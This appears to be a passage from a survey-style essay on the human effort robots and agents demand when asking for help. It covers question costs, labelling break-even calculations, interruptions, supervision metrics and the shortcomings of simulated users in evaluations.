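More input from a person can be a good or a bad sign. In *Talking-to-Build* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people built in Minecraft, either by typing requests in ordinary language to GPT-4 Turbo or by typing exact commands with coordinates. People issued 12.3 commands per session and took about 15 minutes with ordinary language, compared with 8.7 commands and less than 13 minutes with exact commands.

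Sun and colleagues interpret the extra input as engagement, and participants rated the game experience higher with ordinary language (3.36 against 3.00 on a scale from 0 to 4). But participants often had to retry requests because of delays, and the log counts include both retries and new ideas. With ordinary language, the usability rating fell from 3.12 on simple tasks to 2.58 on complex ones, close to the 2.47 for exact commands on complex tasks.

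The researchers also report a faster pace with ordinary language, at 60 seconds per input compared with 84. Dividing the session times by the number of commands gives 74 and 86 seconds, so the difference may be smaller.

### What a saved question is worth

A fuller account of the human effort would add up everything people do for the robot:

time per task = (labelling ÷ number of tasks) + watching + answering + correcting + recovering from mistakes

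Reducing one term can increase another. In KnowNo's food-sorting test, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps, or about 1.7 times in a task with three items. If each question takes 15 seconds of a person's time, that is 26 seconds per task. Asking raised the share of completed tasks from 38% to 74%. If a person needs two minutes to fix a failed task, the 36-point drop in failures saves 43 seconds per task, more than the questions take. If the fix takes only one minute, the drop saves 22 seconds, less than the questions take.

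Labelling comes before any of this. Ren and colleagues report that it took about four hours to label 400 examples for tasks with several steps, or 36 seconds per example. In return, KnowNo asked 0.14 fewer questions per step than Simple Set, the simpler method that trusts the planner's probabilities. At an assumed 15 seconds per question, the labelling pays for itself after about 6,900 steps:

labelling time = 4 × 3,600 = 14,400 seconds

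time saved per step = 0.14 × 15 = 2.1 seconds

break-even point = 14,400 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 6,900 steps

That is about 2,300 sorting tasks. A household whose robot carried out 20 such steps a day would take more than 11 months to break even. The kitchen robot's tasks had one planning step each. Labelling for it took about an hour and a half and again saved 0.14 questions per step, so the break-even point is about 2,600 tasks.

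These figures are rough. Each method was tested in only 50 food-sorting trials, or about 150 steps. If the steps were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the saving would run from about 0.03 to 0.25 questions per step, which puts the break-even point between 3,900 and 29,000 steps. The break-even point depends just as much on the assumed length of a question. It drops to 1,700 steps if each question takes a minute because the person also has to find their place again in what they were doing.

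The sum also leaves out the effort of setting up Simple Set, which, like KnowNo, needs examples with known answers if it is tuned to match KnowNo's planning errors. Compared with the untuned version, which asked at 87% of steps, KnowNo asks 0.29 fewer questions per step and makes up for its setup effort after about 3,300 steps, although the untuned version may make fewer mistakes.

Several other factors could move the break-even point:

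- KnowNo's sets were smaller, so its remaining questions take less time to read.
- A hundred robots in similar kitchens could share one calibration set, and each would then need only about 69 steps to cover its part of the labelling.
- A new planner or a different kitchen may require fresh labels before the old ones have paid for themselves.
- The calculation gives no value to the guarantee, which is the main reason to calibrate.

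### The cost of an interruption

In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) tested how much a robot's questions disturb someone who is busy. Thirty people aged 18 to 22 each walked to one of four workstations while trying to remember ten words. A robot had to bring the right pen for that station, and on the way it asked where the person was going. A hidden operator controlled the robot. Each person did one run without a question, then 15 in which the question's wording, its timing and the distance between person and robot varied.

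The questions reduced recall only slightly, but people rated the robot as less helpful and more distracting when it asked. The design may have contributed to those ratings, because the run without a question always came first and the operator's script had the robot bring the right pen whatever the person answered, so a reply never improved the robot's help. The experiment also couldn't show whether questions slow people down, because a metronome set the walking pace and left time to reply.

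A larger user study, *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), also found that people kept up their performance despite interruptions. When the robot considered how interruptible people were, it did better at its own task and people viewed it more favourably. Interruptions may do more harm when people are supervising robots. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites earlier research in which switching between tasks increased errors and delays.

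*LazyDAgger* (2021) measures a supervisor's burden by the number of switches between robot and human control. Its training method reduced switches by up to 79% compared with an earlier method, SafeDAgger, while improving the robot's performance. But under this measure, a five-second takeover counts the same as a five-minute one.

### The cost of watching

Help rates leave out the help that people initiate and the time they spend watching for mistakes. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) gave customers of a robot waiter a single button to press when something went wrong. Pressing it signals only that there is a problem. The planner, GPT-4o, then infers the likely mistake from the customer's order and the skills it has already used, and changes its plan.

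The robot served 21 of 38 orders correctly for customers without the button (55%) and 43 of 50 for a different group of customers who had it (86%). Customers pressed the button only eight times, and eight of the successes were recoveries. Without those recoveries, the second group's success rate would have been 70%, still 15 points above the first group's. The button therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement, and the rest may come from chance or from differences between the groups.

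The robot made mistakes on 15 of the 50 orders, and customers saved about half of those orders by pressing the button. Some customers didn't notice a failure, even though they were standing close by at an event. Terashima and colleagues expect people to catch fewer failures when they aren't watching constantly. The button may still reassure people. Average anxiety about the robot's behaviour was 2.2 out of 5 with the button and 3.1 without it, although most people never pressed it.

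A robot that reliably asks for help can relieve people of some of this watching, as Jiang and colleagues found when workload was highest without alerts. An older set of measures estimates how many robots one person could then look after. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review, defines robot attention demand as the fraction of task time a person spends interacting with a robot. Its inverse, fan-out, is the number of similar robots the person can handle at once:

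attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + time the robot works alone)

fan-out = 1 ÷ attention demand

If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, its attention demand is 10% and the fan-out is 10. If the person also needs half a minute to work out what the robot has been doing, attention demand rises to 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or 14%, and the fan-out falls to 7. The expert in AHCE spent 79 seconds on a 21-minute task and could in theory serve about 16 agents, but only if no two needed help at the same time.

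When requests for help coincide, some robots have to wait. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), which trains groups of robots under human supervision, therefore records how long robots stand idle before a person resets them. It also measures "return on human effort", the number of successful tasks per unit of human time. This ratio can favour a robot that completes fewer tasks. For example, 10 successes for 100 seconds of help score higher than 40 successes for 500 seconds.

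People may also be slow to speak up. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), 20 people worked on an assembly task with a robot. After realizing they needed help, they waited an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for it, and two never asked. People may react faster when they see a robot make a mistake than when they need help themselves.

Reviewing the work afterwards avoids interruptions but adds another task for the person. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes a review tool for people who build a house in Minecraft with an agent. The tool plays the person's and the agent's views side by side, marks the agent's decisions on a timeline, and lets the person question GPT-4, which reads a log of the game. If the agent kept chopping wood when there was already enough, the person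 could find out which part of the agent's program was responsible.

Gu and colleagues have not tested the tool with participants. They propose an experiment with three rounds of building, in which some people would use the tool after each round and others wouldn't. To show that a review saves effort overall, the experiment would also have to record how long the reviews take.

### What simulated users leave out

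Many of the results in this field depend on helpers that don't get tired, distracted or called away.

| Result | Helper in the test |
|---|---|
| KnowNo asked at 58% of steps when sorting food | A simulated user who helps faithfully |
| The ASK-TO-ACT agent asked close to the minimum number of questions | A simulated user who knows the whole apartment |
| ReSpAct beat ReAct in ALFWorld | A simulated user who knows where everything is |
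| Small models ignored the price of a question after a failure | A simulated user who is right 80% of the time, however the model words the question |
| ESearch-R1 learned to move less and check its memory more | A simulated user who becomes less helpful with each question |
| R2-VLA met its success target in 11 of 12 cases | A trained network that supplies movements on request |

Real people supplied the help in the main tests of AHCE, MEMO and Hasegawa and colleagues' takeover system, and in one of ARCHITECT's evaluations.

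A delay in answering can hold up the robot without adding to the person's effort. If someone takes two minutes to notice each question in the food-sorting task, the robot waits about three and a half minutes per task, but the person still spends 26 seconds answering. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, users responded to alerts immediately. In their study with a real robot, recovery averaged 14 seconds after a simple alert and 11 seconds after a learned one, including the person's reaction time. Those participants were at the control screen, so someone cooking or working in another room would probably take longer.

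Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people on 165 customer-service tasks for agents without bodies. They had 451 people play the customer, then gave the same role to 31 language models. The models were too cooperative. They tended to provide all the information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and adjusted without complaint after an agent's mistake when a person would have objected. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

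The best model at simulating users scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to real users, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't consistently more realistic. A simulated user that volunteers everything at the start is especially misleading when testing a robot that asks questions, because the robot has less left to ask about and its help rate looks lower than it would with a person.

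Simulating users can understate or overstate an agent's performance. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted success rates by up to nine percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. In ReSpAct's shopping test, the agent succeeded far more often with a human than with a simulated user. Researchers therefore can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

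Checking the simulated user first may not reveal the problem either. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered simulated users so that they gave one agent more favourable feedback. The alteration changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the three sets of tests for judging simulated users detected it.
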